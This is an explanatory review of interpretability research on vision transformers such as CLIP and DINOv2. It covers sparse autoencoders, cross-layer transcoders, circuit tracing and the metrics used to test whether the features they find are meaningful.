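If a lack of names had held vision back, we would expect CLIP's vision transformers to be explained first and models without any labels last. The dates partly fit. The first decomposition of CLIP's ViT appeared in October 2023, the same month that Vilas and colleagues applied the logit lens to ViTs trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 class names. A similar decomposition of DINO and DINOv2 followed in June 2024, and it relied on CLIP to supply the words. Hugo Fry's early SAE on a vision transformer also used CLIP.

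But the shortage of names doesn't explain why this work started so late. OpenAI released a CLIP model with a ViT in January 2021, and Anthropic published the mathematics for splitting a transformer's output by layer and head that December. TextSpan used texts from ChatGPT, which came later, but a list of common English words also worked, though less well. Someone could have built a version of TextSpan nearly two years earlier. The shortage probably limited what researchers could explain about a ViT more than it delayed their work.

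Researchers also had a practical reason to study CLIP, because many image generators and vision-language models were built on it. Its output also depended heavily on its last few layers. When Balasubramanian and colleagues removed layers starting from the end, CLIP's accuracy quickly fell to zero, while models trained on ImageNet declined gradually and failed only after losing more than half of their layers. An analysis of the last four layers therefore covers more of what determines the output in CLIP than in DeiT. DINOv2, which was trained only on images, lost accuracy as quickly as CLIP, so this advantage doesn't seem to come from training with text.

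## What did sparse autoencoders find when they reached vision encoders?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions from a model's activations, and a researcher then works out what each direction means, usually from the images that activate it most. Unlike TextSpan and SpLiCE, it can find concepts that nobody has put on a list of words. SAEs therefore suit DINO, which has no text encoder, and the early layers of any ViT, where many features have no name.

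### How an SAE splits an activation

Let x be one token's residual vector, with d numbers. The encoder turns it into scores for n features, where n is usually many times larger than d, and sets negative scores to zero:

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

The decoder then tries to rebuild x from the features that remain active:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of f is that feature's activation. Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets b to minimise

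‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the activations times a constant λ, which pushes most of them to zero. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) used this version in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. A TopK SAE replaces this penalty with a rule that keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. It minimises the reconstruction error, usually with a small extra term to reactivate inactive features.

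Suppose x has only two coordinates, the dictionary has three features, the offsets are zero and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. For x = (3, 4), the scores are:

| Feature | Direction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Green | (1, 0) | 3 |
| Round | (0, 1) | 4 |
| Granny Smith apple | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 |

With k = 1, a TopK SAE keeps only "Granny Smith" and returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect copy. Three units of "green" plus four of "round" would also give (3, 4), but those activations total 7 instead of 5, so the λ penalty also favours the single feature, and would do so even if the model treated colour and shape separately.

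The TopK SAE reconstructs some vectors only approximately. For x = (3, 1), the scores are 3, 1 and 2.6, and the SAE returns (3, 0). The squared error is 1 and the squared length of x is 10, so the SAE leaves 10 per cent unexplained.

### A method that began with pictures

Olshausen and Field trained a similar model in 1996 on small patches of natural photographs, penalizing both reconstruction error and activity. It learned edge detectors much like the cells that physiologists had found in the visual cortex. According to Stevens and colleagues, researchers later used sparse autoencoders to improve image representations in 2013, and applied them to word embeddings in 2018 and to transformer language models by 2019. Olshausen himself published one of the language projects with Yun, Chen and LeCun in 2021.

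By 2021 vision researchers had both a ViT and a method that had started in their own field. But they probably had no good reason to expect readable features from a large transformer until the language-model results of autumn 2023 gave them one.

### The first SAEs on a ViT

In spring 2024 Hugo Fry trained an SAE on a late layer of CLIP's ViT-Large. He used only the CLS token's residual vector, so that the features would describe whole pictures. On average, 26 features were active per image. One feature responded to French things, from the national football kit to a Dassault fighter jet, and others responded to the 1950s, Harry Potter and animals eating other animals. Rao and colleagues independently trained an SAE on a CLIP vision transformer at about the same time.

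The photographs that activate a feature most strongly can make it look more coherent than it is, so Fry also put a game online in which people guess an image from its active features alone. He optimised images to activate a few features, too. The image for a tennis feature contained rackets, balls, wristbands and the letters ATP, for Association of Tennis Professionals.

The dictionary was much less rich than its size suggests, because nearly all of its roughly 65,000 features fired rarely, on unrelated images, and had almost the same encoder direction. An SAE a quarter of the size had the same problem. Fry suspected that the training data was the cause. ImageNet covers only a narrow part of what CLIP can represent (118 of its 1,000 classes are dogs), so a few features may be enough to reconstruct most activations. This narrowness may also explain why CLIP's loss on ImageNet unexpectedly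 fell from 1.895 to 1.775 when Fry replaced the real activations with the SAE's reconstructions. The SAE may have discarded information that CLIP needs only for other kinds of images.

Readers were surprised that Fry's SAE worked so well with about a million images, because SAEs for even small language models train on a thousand times as many examples. Fry replied that he had hardly needed to adjust the settings. This counts against the idea that features in ViTs are unusually hard to extract, at least in late layers of CLIP.

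Daujotas (2024), in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, trained an SAE on the final image vectors of a larger CLIP model, ViT-bigG-14. The image generator Kandinsky 2.2 could then draw the effect of changing a feature. Daujotas made an "icon" for each feature by generating a picture from a standard template with that feature raised to 7.5 times the highest activation in the data. A human rater judged that 88 per cent of 200 random icons clearly showed the intended change, such as the subject turning into an American robin or the picture showing three of something.

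The directions therefore have consistent effects on the generator. They are weaker evidence of how CLIP works, because the SAE comes after CLIP's last layer. The changes were also very large. One person who tried the online demo found that steering tended to quickly push pictures outside the range the generator could handle. About 105,000 of the SAE's 163,840 features never fired on any image, which Daujotas took as a sign of too little training.

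Later SAEs were trained on much more data. *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders*, inspired by Gemma Scope, describes eight TopK SAEs for different layers of a CLIP ViT-L/14. Each was trained on 1.2 billion tokens from 4.5 million images, using all 257 tokens per image instead of only the CLS token.

### Did CNNs get SAEs any sooner?

Researchers applied SAEs to CNNs and ViTs at about the same time, which suggests that attention and patch tokens were not the main barrier. Although researchers had been studying the features of InceptionV1, a CNN, for years, Liv Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* did not appear until June 2024, a few weeks after Fry's SAE. Gorton found the curve detectors missing from the original family and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features.

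The timing suggests that progress on both kinds of vision model depended on a method that had already worked on language models. But this is only one comparison, and researchers may have felt less need for SAEs on a CNN whose neurons were often readable without them. An SAE also treats activations as a collection of vectors and ignores how the model computed them. So the early success of SAEs on ViTs shows that the transformer architecture didn't prevent researchers from finding features, but gives little evidence about whether it made circuits harder to trace.

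In *Uncovering Branch-specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) extended the work on the CNN to its later layers. He found several examples of related features grouped in the same branch of an Inception module.

### Changing a feature to test it

A feature can have a clear meaning without affecting the model's answer. In *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, Joseph gives the example of a "pie" feature in a small CLIP model. It may help the model recognise pies, or it may just happen to be active when a pie is present. Researchers can test this by changing the feature's activation and checking whether the model's answer changes.

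Stevens and colleagues turned this into a general procedure. They encode an activation x as features f, change one or more entries to get f′, and decode the result. They then add back the part of x that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that the SAE's own errors don't affect the outcome:

x′ = (x − x̂) + W_dec f′ + b_dec

Since x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec, this simplifies to

x′ = x + W_dec (f′ − f)

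The intervention therefore adds or removes some of a feature's direction and leaves everything else unchanged. The researchers pass x′ through the rest of the system and compare the result with the original output.

Researchers trained SAEs with 24,576 features each on patch tokens from an intermediate layer of CLIP's ViT-B/16 and of DINOv2. When they changed features for a bird's markings, the predicted species changed as expected. In a model that labels each part of a scene, they could suppress "sand" or "grass" without disturbing the other labels.

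Stevens and colleagues also compared what CLIP and DINOv2 had learned. One CLIP feature responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the flag of Argentina. Another responded to crashes, including cartoon ones. The DINOv2 feature closest to the Brazilian one also responded to Brazilian images, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps. The researchers concluded that training with text gives CLIP knowledge about the world that purely visual training can't provide.

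The difference is consistent with the Spider-Man neuron in CLIP's convolutional version, but the evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. CLIP and DINOv2 also trained on different images. The lack of a "Brazil" feature in an SAE doesn't prove that DINOv2 lacks the information. It could be spread over several features or lie in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

Other researchers used such changes to improve a model's behaviour. Lim, Choi and colleagues introduced PatchSAE in December 2024. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to raise classification accuracy by masking features according to the class. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), Sonia Joseph and colleagues suppressed CLIP's features for blond hair, which made it more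 accurate at classifying gender in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits. Suppressing features worked best in the middle layers, and it also helped defend CLIP against misleading text.

### Reading 6,600 features

Most of this work examined one layer, usually a late one, and showed selected examples. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) covers every layer of three similarly sized models: a ViT trained on labels, DINOv2 with registers, and CLIP. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream and chose ones that left less than 15 per cent of the activations unexplained. Training took 12 to 14 hours per model on a single gaming graphics card, so cost can't have kept many laboratories from doing this.

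The researchers first tested whether features were easier to understand than neurons. For each layer, they drew 640 examples at random from both and rated each as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing whether it was a feature or a neuron. Sixteen students with no special knowledge of the field then did the same. Both groups found features clearly more interpretable in every layer. Scores were lowest in the middle layers, where some features responded to vanishing points or the narrow space between two objects, for example.

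The test was probably easier for the SAEs than it sounds, because the "neurons" appear to be coordinates of the residual stream. Those axes are largely arbitrary, so any method that finds better directions should beat them. MLP neurons would have been a harder comparison. Fry had looked at MLP neurons in ViT-Large and thought each mixed about three or four unrelated things, but this was one person's impression. According to a comment under Daujotas's post, Gabriel Goh, first author on the 2021 study of CLIP's neurons, expected the opposite. He had found those neurons surprisingly sparse, which could leave SAEs less to improve than in language models.

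The researchers then annotated 200 features per layer, 6,600 in all, and cross-checked one another's interpretations. As in CNNs, colours and lines were common in early layers and objects in late ones. Early-layer features had often looked meaningless in previous work because people had looked at whole images to interpret them. Many of these features respond to only one or two patches, and their meaning became clear once the researchers displayed those patches separately.

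Dividing images into patches affected what the model learned. One feature in the first layer detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lies within a single patch. By the sixth layer, a feature could recognise the foreheads of many different animals.

Some features respond to a place in the picture. To find them, the researchers compared how often a feature fired at each of the T patch positions, p_t, with how often it fired overall, p:

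I = (1/T) Σ [p_t log(p_t / p) + (1 − p_t) log((1 − p_t) / (1 − p))]

A feature that fires equally often everywhere scores 0. One that always fires in the left half and never in the right scores log 2, or about 0.69. The researchers counted any feature above 0.05 as a position detector. This threshold is low, since a "sky" feature that fired on a fifth of patches in the upper half and none in the lower half would score about 0.07. But they report a clear gap between position detectors and other features, so the exact threshold made little difference.

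In early layers, these features respond to particular rows, columns or patches, and together they cover the whole image. InceptionV1 did not need to learn position in the same way because its activations stay in a grid. The researchers also found that early position detectors contribute to a later feature that fires on the left side of an object.

### From features to circuits

To connect the features, the paper builds a "residual replacement model", a graph in which each node is a feature and each edge joins features in neighbouring layers. It finds the circuit for a photograph by working backwards:

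1. In the last layer, select the k features with the largest estimated effect on the score for the class.
2. In the layer before, select the k features that have the largest effect through the ones already selected.
3. Repeat until the first layer.

The simplest circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith has three features per layer. Features for green dominate the first six layers. Features for round shapes appear next and lead to a feature for round fruit. Near the end, a feature that fires only for Granny Smiths combines colour and shape.

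This is a plausible story, so it needs a test. The paper expresses a circuit's faithfulness as a ratio:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the class score minus the average score of all classes, C is the circuit, G the full graph and ∅ an empty circuit. If the full graph scores 12, the empty one 2 and the circuit 10, faithfulness is 0.8. The researchers calculated it on 1,500 ImageNet pictures for circuits of many sizes, from no features to all of them, and summarised each curve as a percentage:

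| Circuit made of | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Features, each chosen by its total effect | 64.9 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
| Features, chosen by working backwards | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| The same, with corrected gradients | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Neurons, with both improvements | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |

The 94.1 per cent means that faithfulness rises quickly as the circuit grows, not that three features per layer reproduce 94 per cent of the ViT's score. The comparison with random features is more reassuring than the comparison with neurons, which has the same weakness as the ratings if the neurons are again coordinates of the residual stream.

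Correcting the gradients made the largest difference for all three models. Ordinary gradients can mislead when, for example, a step divides a vector x by its standard deviation, σ. Doubling x also doubles σ, so x/σ stays the same. A gradient that accounts for both changes therefore assigns x a total contribution of zero, although the output came entirely from x. Treating σ as a constant makes the contributions add up to the output. The paper builds on LibraGrad, an existing method that removes or rescales such paths in the gradient, and applies the same idea to the normalising step inside the SAEs.

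With the same features, the circuit for CLIP scored 52.2 per cent before the correction and 82.3 per cent after it. Researchers who carried over the usual gradient method from language models could easily have concluded that CLIP's computation was too tangled to trace, which may help explain why vision interpretability lagged.

Faithfulness concerns only the final score, so a circuit could be faithful even if its edges were wrong. The researchers also switched off the selected features in one layer and measured how far the activation of the selected features in later layers fell. The average fall was about 54 per cent in each model, against 31 to 36 per cent for random circuits. Cross-Layer Attribution, which Rajaram and colleagues designed for CNNs, did as well or slightly better on this test, but its circuits were much less faithful, at 56.3 per cent for the ViT and 36.7 per cent for CLIP.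 Rajaram and colleagues hadn't published their code, so the results for their method depend on a new implementation.

The SAE features also don't account for everything in the circuits. Each layer has an extra node for whatever its SAE failed to reconstruct, and this error seems to matter a good deal in a few layers of the Granny Smith circuit. Each circuit also explains only one photograph, whereas language researchers can choose a task, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and study many sentences that require it. According to the paper, averaging the circuits for photographs of the same class may not produce anything meaningful, because the model may reach the same label by different routes.

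### Taking the graffiti out of "freight car"

The circuits did help find shortcuts. Many of ImageNet's freight cars have graffiti on them. In the ViT's circuit for one such picture, features for graffiti, containers and wheels fed into the freight-car feature. The researchers searched seven classes for such shortcuts, including bird feeders for hummingbirds and eucalyptus for koalas. For each class, they hand-picked one feature from a single picture's circuit and switched it off.

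They then tested whether the model could tell pictures of the real thing from pictures that contained only the shortcut. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. SpuFix, an earlier method that analyses all the training images of a class, reached 0.917.

Impressively, a feature from one picture worked almost as well as an analysis of the whole class. Earlier work had already identified shortcuts in all seven classes, which helped the researchers know where to look. The experiment shows that they could find and remove a known shortcut. Discovering an unknown one would be harder, because someone would have to read circuits for many classes and notice which features didn't belong.

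### Replacing the MLPs

While an SAE reconstructs the vector it receives, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP when the model runs. By 2025, Joseph and colleagues had included transcoders for CLIP in the Prisma toolkit. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), features from one layer can also contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs. Chatzoudis and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to use CLTs for vision models.

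If x_i is the input to the MLP in layer i, the CLT computes sparse features z_i from it and predicts the output of the MLP in layer j as

ŷ_j = Σ z_i W_(i→j), summed over all layers i up to j

A 12-layer model therefore needs 12 encoders and 78 decoders. The researchers trained CLTs on two CLIP models, with 16 times as many features as coordinates, and in the main version at most 128 features could be active per token. They then replaced the MLPs and let any errors carry through to later layers. For CLIP's ViT-B/32, accuracy (in per cent) changed as follows:

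| Test | Original model | All layers, CLS token only | Last five layers, all tokens | All layers, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | 61.74 | 62.08 | 51.12 |
| COCO | 43.12 | 43.36 | 43.10 | 39.12 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | 80.86 | 80.44 | 68.90 |

The CLS column reports a weak test, although its results look like a complete success. The MLPs still process every patch as before, and the CLS token can collect the results through attention. Gandelsman and colleagues had also found that the MLPs' direct contributions to CLIP's output matter little, so accuracy in this test may not depend much on how good the CLT is.

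The last column is the harder test. The model lost 10.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 11.5 on ImageNet-100, mostly because of errors in the early processing of patches. Ordinary transcoders, which work one layer at a time, did slightly better on all three datasets. ViT-B/16, which has smaller patches, was tested with another version of the CLT, and its accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell only from 84.34 to 83.12 per cent. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that smaller patches are easier to describe with a few features because each contains less information.

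A CLT has the advantage of splitting each MLP's output into contributions from individual layers. Most of the output came from features in the same layer for patch tokens, but from features in many layers for the CLS token.

The researchers checked these scores by changing the prediction for the last MLP. On ImageNet-100, accuracy fell from 80.54 to 74.94 per cent without the highest-scoring layer, but was 80.56 per cent with only the top four. Results on the other datasets gave the scores less support. On COCO, removing the top layer caused a drop of only 0.3 points. On CIFAR-100, keeping only the top four gave 59.96 per cent, hardly better than the 59.68 per cent without the top one.

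These scores show which layers matter but don't identify the features responsible. They also leave out the attention heads, which the CLT doesn't replace. Chatzoudis and colleagues plan to add the heads and to trace how early visual features combine into later concepts. Language researchers were already doing this with CLTs in 2025.

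## Do the features found in vision encoders hold up when tested?

Researchers quickly applied SAEs to vision transformers but took longer to test whether the features meant anything. One early warning was a high L0, the number of SAE features active at once on one token, which should be small if a person is to read the result. Joseph and colleagues put the L0 of good SAEs for GPT-2 Small at 12 to 74 per token. Their own SAEs for CLIP's ViT-B/32 needed about 500 or more active features per patch to explain a similar share of the activations.

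They suggest that the gap shrinks if you count per input. ViT-B/32 processes about 50 patches, while GPT-2 can read up to 1,024 tokens:

500 × 50 = 25,000 active features per image

25,000 / 1,024 ≈ 25 per token

That is within the range for GPT-2 only if one image is treated as equivalent to the longest text GPT-2 can process, and there is no obvious reason to do so. A 50-token paragraph has between 600 and 3,700 active features in total, so the image has at least about seven times as many. The answer also depends on patch size. With 16-pixel patches, an image has 196 patches, and if each still needed 500 features, the same calculation would give about 96 features per token.

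The original comparison seems fairer because an SAE decomposes one vector at a time, and the residual stream vectors of ViT-B/32 and GPT-2 Small both have 768 dimensions. Interpreting a single patch token still requires reading 500 features.

Some of Prisma's SAEs were even less sparse. Those trained on all tokens of CLIP's residual stream averaged more than 1,000 active features in 11 of the 12 layers. That is hardly sparse, because 768 independent directions are enough to reconstruct any vector of 768 numbers exactly.

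These SAEs also explained about 98 per cent of the variance, and explaining the last few per cent may take many more features. In one late layer, an SAE for image patches with a much stronger sparsity penalty used 89 features and explained 72 per cent. TopK SAEs for the CLS token explained 84 to 96 per cent with 64 features. How strongly the researchers enforced sparsity therefore explains part of the puzzle. It may not explain all of it, because their TopK SAEs still had polysemantic features, which they took as a sign that 64 or even 128 features was too few.

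Joseph and colleagues offer other explanations. Images may contain more information than text, which is plausible because a 32-by-32-pixel patch has 3,072 colour values, while a GPT-2 token is one of about 50,000 options. The CLS token and the patch tokens may need different treatment. SAEs for the CLS token used less than 5 per cent of their features in the first few layers and nearly all of them in the last, as the token gathered information about the whole image. Training methods developed for language may also not suit images.

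Their most extreme example is doubtful. They give an L0 of 122,631 for the SAE that Daujotas trained on the encoder used with Kandinsky. Daujotas had reported that about 105,000 of its 163,840 features never fired, which would leave fewer than 59,000 that could be active.

### Reconstructions that lower the loss

Joseph and colleagues found that replacing CLIP's activations with an SAE's imperfect reconstruction at some layers lowered the model's loss. They suggest that the SAE removes noise. The effect was largest for the CLS token in the last layer, where a TopK SAE lowered the loss from 6.7622 to 6.7578. Some layers of DINO showed the same effect.

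For CLIP, the SAE's improvement was only 3 per cent of the difference between the model's normal loss and its loss when the researchers set the layer's output to zero. That second loss was almost exactly ln 1,000, or about 6.908, which is the loss from guessing evenly among 1,000 classes.

Prisma's SAEs were trained on ImageNet, like Hugo Fry's, so they too may have discarded information that CLIP needs only for other kinds of images. If so, a lower loss would show that the SAE suits ImageNet but not that it has found the features CLIP uses.

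### Measuring whether a feature's images look alike

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a way to score features without reading them one by one. Their Monosemanticity Score measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. Let a_n be the feature's activation on image n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let s_nm be the cosine similarity between images n and m according to another model, usually DINOv2. For N images, the published formula is

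MS = Σ a_n a_m s_nm / (N(N − 1))

where the sum covers all pairs of different images. A pair counts most when both images activate the feature strongly.

One test compared the features of SAEs on a large CLIP ViT with the model's original coordinates. The best original coordinate in each layer scored 0.01, while the best SAE feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86, even when the SAE had no more features than the layer had coordinates. In the last layer, about 90 per cent of such an SAE's features beat the original coordinates.

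People mostly agreed with the score. In 1,000 questions, Pach and colleagues showed participants the 16 top images for each of two neurons and asked which set looked more focused on a single thing. The majority choice matched the score 79 per cent of the time. Agreement was 56 per cent when the two scores were nearly equal and 94 per cent when they were furthest apart.

This supports the score as a measure of whether top images look alike. It is weaker evidence about lower activations, where the 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues found that people understood units much less well. The score also depends on how DINOv2 compares images. CLIP's "Brazil" feature, which responds to a flag, a city and a pavement pattern, might score badly because those images look different, although a person would immediately see the connection.

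The comparison with the original coordinates also has a weakness. These coordinates can be negative, so after rescaling, an image on which a coordinate is zero may still count about half as much as the image that activates it most. Most photographs then contribute to the coordinate's score, which probably ends up close to the average similarity across all pairs of photographs. An SAE feature avoids this problem because it is exactly zero on most images.

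There is better evidence that the features have an effect. Pach and colleagues placed an SAE between CLIP and the language model in LLaVA and asked LLaVA to describe ImageNet photographs in one word. When they set a feature to a high value, the similarity between LLaVA's word and the images that most activated the feature rose from 0.211 to 0.263. Similarity averaged 0.185 for random pairs of images and class names and 0.283 for correct pairs.

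A more serious problem is that the published formula gives very low scores to rarely active features, even highly specific ones. Suppose a feature fires fully on 10 almost identical photographs of koalas out of 1,000 images, and on nothing else. Counting each pair in both orders, 90 pairs contribute about 1 each. The formula divides their sum by the total number of pairs, 1,000 × 999, which gives a score of about 0.00009. Dividing by the total weight, 90, would give about 1. Pach and colleagues report about 0.9 for a koala feature, so they probably divided by the total weight.

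### Can a language model predict when a feature fires?

Language-model researchers more often use the autointerpretability score, which applies OpenAI's 2023 method for GPT-2 neurons to SAE features. A large language model (LLM) names a feature, and the same model or another one predicts the feature's activations from the name. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the name didn't help predict the activations.

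It took more than three years for this method to be adapted to SAEs on vision models, judging by Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, who knew of no earlier version. They worked with image patches, since a patch is the nearest equivalent of a word:

1. Divide each image into a 4-by-4 grid and have LLaVA describe each square.
2. Take the ten images that activate a feature most. Show an LLM the descriptions and activations for five of them, and ask what the squares with high activations have in common.
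3. Give an LLM that answer and the descriptions for the other five images and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation in each square.
4. Compare the 160 predictions with the real activations.

They tested three types of SAE on three encoders (DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT) and three datasets (bird photographs, 100 ImageNet classes and Caltech 101, which contains object pictures). The third type, matching pursuit, picks features one at a time, each chosen to explain what the previous ones didn't. Each type has nine results, one for each combination of encoder and dataset, and the last column below gives their average.

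| SAE type | Features active per patch | Variance explained (%) | Monosemanticity Score | Autointerpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 6,100 | 93–99 | 0.003–0.106 | 0.26 |
| TopK | about 2,400 | 90–99 | 0.002–0.058 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 100 | 89–99 | 0.0004–0.015 | 0.35 |

All of them reconstructed the activations well, yet no combination scored above 0.43 for autointerpretability. Text features can also score low. Chiaburu and colleagues cite about 0.15 from an earlier study of text, though it used different models. In DINOv2's last layer, features from a standard SAE averaged 0.35 on the bird photographs, compared with 0.28 for the original coordinates. This improvement is smaller than the Monosemanticity Scores of Pach and colleagues would suggest.

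Across the 27 combinations, most of the standard metrics correlated at most moderately with one another, and none correlated highly with the autointerpretability score. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single metric of this kind is enough to show that an SAE is interpretable. Sparsity also correlated strongly with having two almost identical directions, even though a good SAE should in theory have both few active features and nearly perpendicular directions.

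These results are a useful warning, but the SAEs were unusual. The encoders' patch vectors have 384 or 768 numbers, and two of the three SAE types used far more active features than that to reconstruct each vector. The SAEs also had only three levels of sparsity, so any correlation with sparsity is mostly a comparison of three designs. Chiaburu and colleagues used the Monosemanticity Score formula as printed. It gave the sparsest SAEs the lowest scores, as the koala example suggests it would, while autointerpretability scored them highest. At least some of the disagreement between the two metrics may therefore come from the formula.

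Their user study is too small to settle which metric is right. It had usable data from 16 participants and covered two features, one for branches and one for water. Over 14 images, the LLM's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with people's (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The LLM predicted both features better than the average participant did, but two features can't show whether the score ranks hundreds of them correctly. More reassuringly, when the researchers shuffled the descriptions, the average score fell from 0.35 to about zero, so the predictions did depend on what was in the squares.

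### The brightest patch may not be the cause

All these methods start from the images or patches where a feature is most active. But in a ViT, attention may have moved the relevant information into those patches from other parts of the image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) therefore traces a feature's activation back to the input patches.

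Researchers have used attribution methods, which usually explain a class score, to explain a feature's activation instead. In one picture, a feature they called "Despair" was most active on a patch of floor. The attribution map highlighted spilled pills elsewhere, and the feature fired only when pills appeared with a frowning face. Another feature looked like a detector for open mouths but fired only when eyes and a nose were also present.

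To test the maps, Han and colleagues started from a blank image and added patches of the original in order of importance. If the order is right, the feature's activation should recover quickly. In the CLIP ViT-L/14 layers they tested, ordering patches by attribution worked much better than ordering them by activation. The best attribution method adapted relevance propagation, the idea behind Chefer and colleagues' maps, to transformers. The test is artificial because a few patches on a blank background look nothing like the training images, but this applies to both orderings.

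The researchers also checked the first 100 features in each layer for ones whose activation and attribution highlighted different parts of the image. Such features were rare before layer 9 and most common in layer 22, at about 14 per cent. They included abstract ones such as "three". The count rests on the researchers' own judgement, but it suggests that most features can still be identified from where they fire, though the rest are easy to misname. High-norm tokens could be one reason, since they store information about the whole image in patches of plain background, but the study didn't test this.

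### Editing a bird's belly

A feature's label can also be wrong because two things usually appear together. A feature labeled "striped belly" might actually respond to the kind of branch that striped birds sit on. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in two steps.

First, they matched features to things that people had labelled in photographs, such as the colour and pattern of a bird's parts. They measured each match with the F1 score, which is 1 if the feature fires on exactly the labelled images:

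F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Suppose 100 birds have striped bellies, and a feature fires on 60 of them and on 20 birds without striped bellies. Its F1 is 120 / (120 + 20 + 40) = 0.67. If a second feature fires on 30 of the 40 striped birds the first one missed and on 5 more birds without stripes, the two together score 180 / (180 + 25 + 10) = 0.84. Klotz and colleagues allowed up to three features per label, because SAEs often split one concept between several features. This consistently gave better matches than using one feature.

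Second, they used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. The generator either changed part of a bird, such as replacing a plain breast with a spotted one, or removed an object from a busy scene. They checked the pictures with a classifier and by hand. If the "spotted" features switch on in 50 per cent of pairs and the "plain" features switch off in 30 per cent, the score is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The maximum is 2 for the birds and 1 for the scenes, because removing an object adds nothing new for features to detect.

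On this test, an SAE with untrained, random weights scored close to zero, while trained SAEs did clearly better. The Monosemanticity Score, averaged over all features, was nearly the same for trained SAEs, untrained SAEs and random activations. Pach and colleagues designed it for individual features, so averaging may not be a fair test of it, but researchers do use such averages to compare SAEs.

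Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. On the bird photographs, TopK SAEs matched the labels better as they grew to 2,048 features, but their response to edits peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary has more chances to contain a feature that happens to coincide with a label. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend moderate sizes. They compared only SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features, trained on embeddings of the bird photographs or scenes themselves, so the advice may not hold for dictionaries of 49,152 features trained on more varied pictures.

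Features that nobody labelled also don't count toward success on this test, although finding them was one of the main reasons to use SAEs on vision models. Such findings remain the hardest to check.

### Similar doubts about language models

The evidence for language SAEs is weaker than many researchers had assumed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic of two versions, where some features were much more common than others, three of four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. The features the SAEs recovered were mainly the most common ones.

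On real language models, the researchers fixed part of each SAE at random values and trained the rest. These partly random SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), detecting concepts from a few features (0.69 against 0.72), and editing the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72).

The features could still reflect a lot of learning. In the least restrictive version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, but it could also have a similarity of 0.6 with something meaningful. Even so, the result means that a high automated interpretability score is weak evidence that training found the model's own features. That applies equally to the version for images. The untrained SAE that Klotz and colleagues used is an easier baseline to beat, since none of it had learned anything.

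In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features could help detect harmful requests to a language model, including requests disguised by new tricks. Classifiers that used a few SAE features did worse than ordinary linear probes on the model's activations. After this and other disappointing results, the team made basic SAE research a lower priority. The SAEs did help the team spot misleading patterns in its data, but Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could do that too. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about that research, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness.

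Sam Marks objected that probing was the wrong test. He thought even a perfect SAE might not classify better than a linear probe, because the probe can learn directly from labelled examples. He expected interpretability to be most useful when nobody has the data to isolate an unwanted concept. He also agreed with a commenter who compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which can help people make sense of data without revealing the "true" directions a model uses.

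Switching off the ViT's graffiti feature is a vision example of the kind Marks had in mind, because it didn't require a labelled set of graffiti pictures. However, SpuFix did slightly better without SAEs. Linear probes also did better than SAE features in vision, recovering the labels of Klotz and colleagues much more accurately.

### Which problems are specific to vision?

Both fields therefore share the most basic problems. Nobody has a list of a real model's true features, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found them, and simpler methods often do as well on practical tasks. Features in vision models have been tested less than those in language models, but the language results were a less reliable standard than they seemed when vision researchers adopted SAEs.

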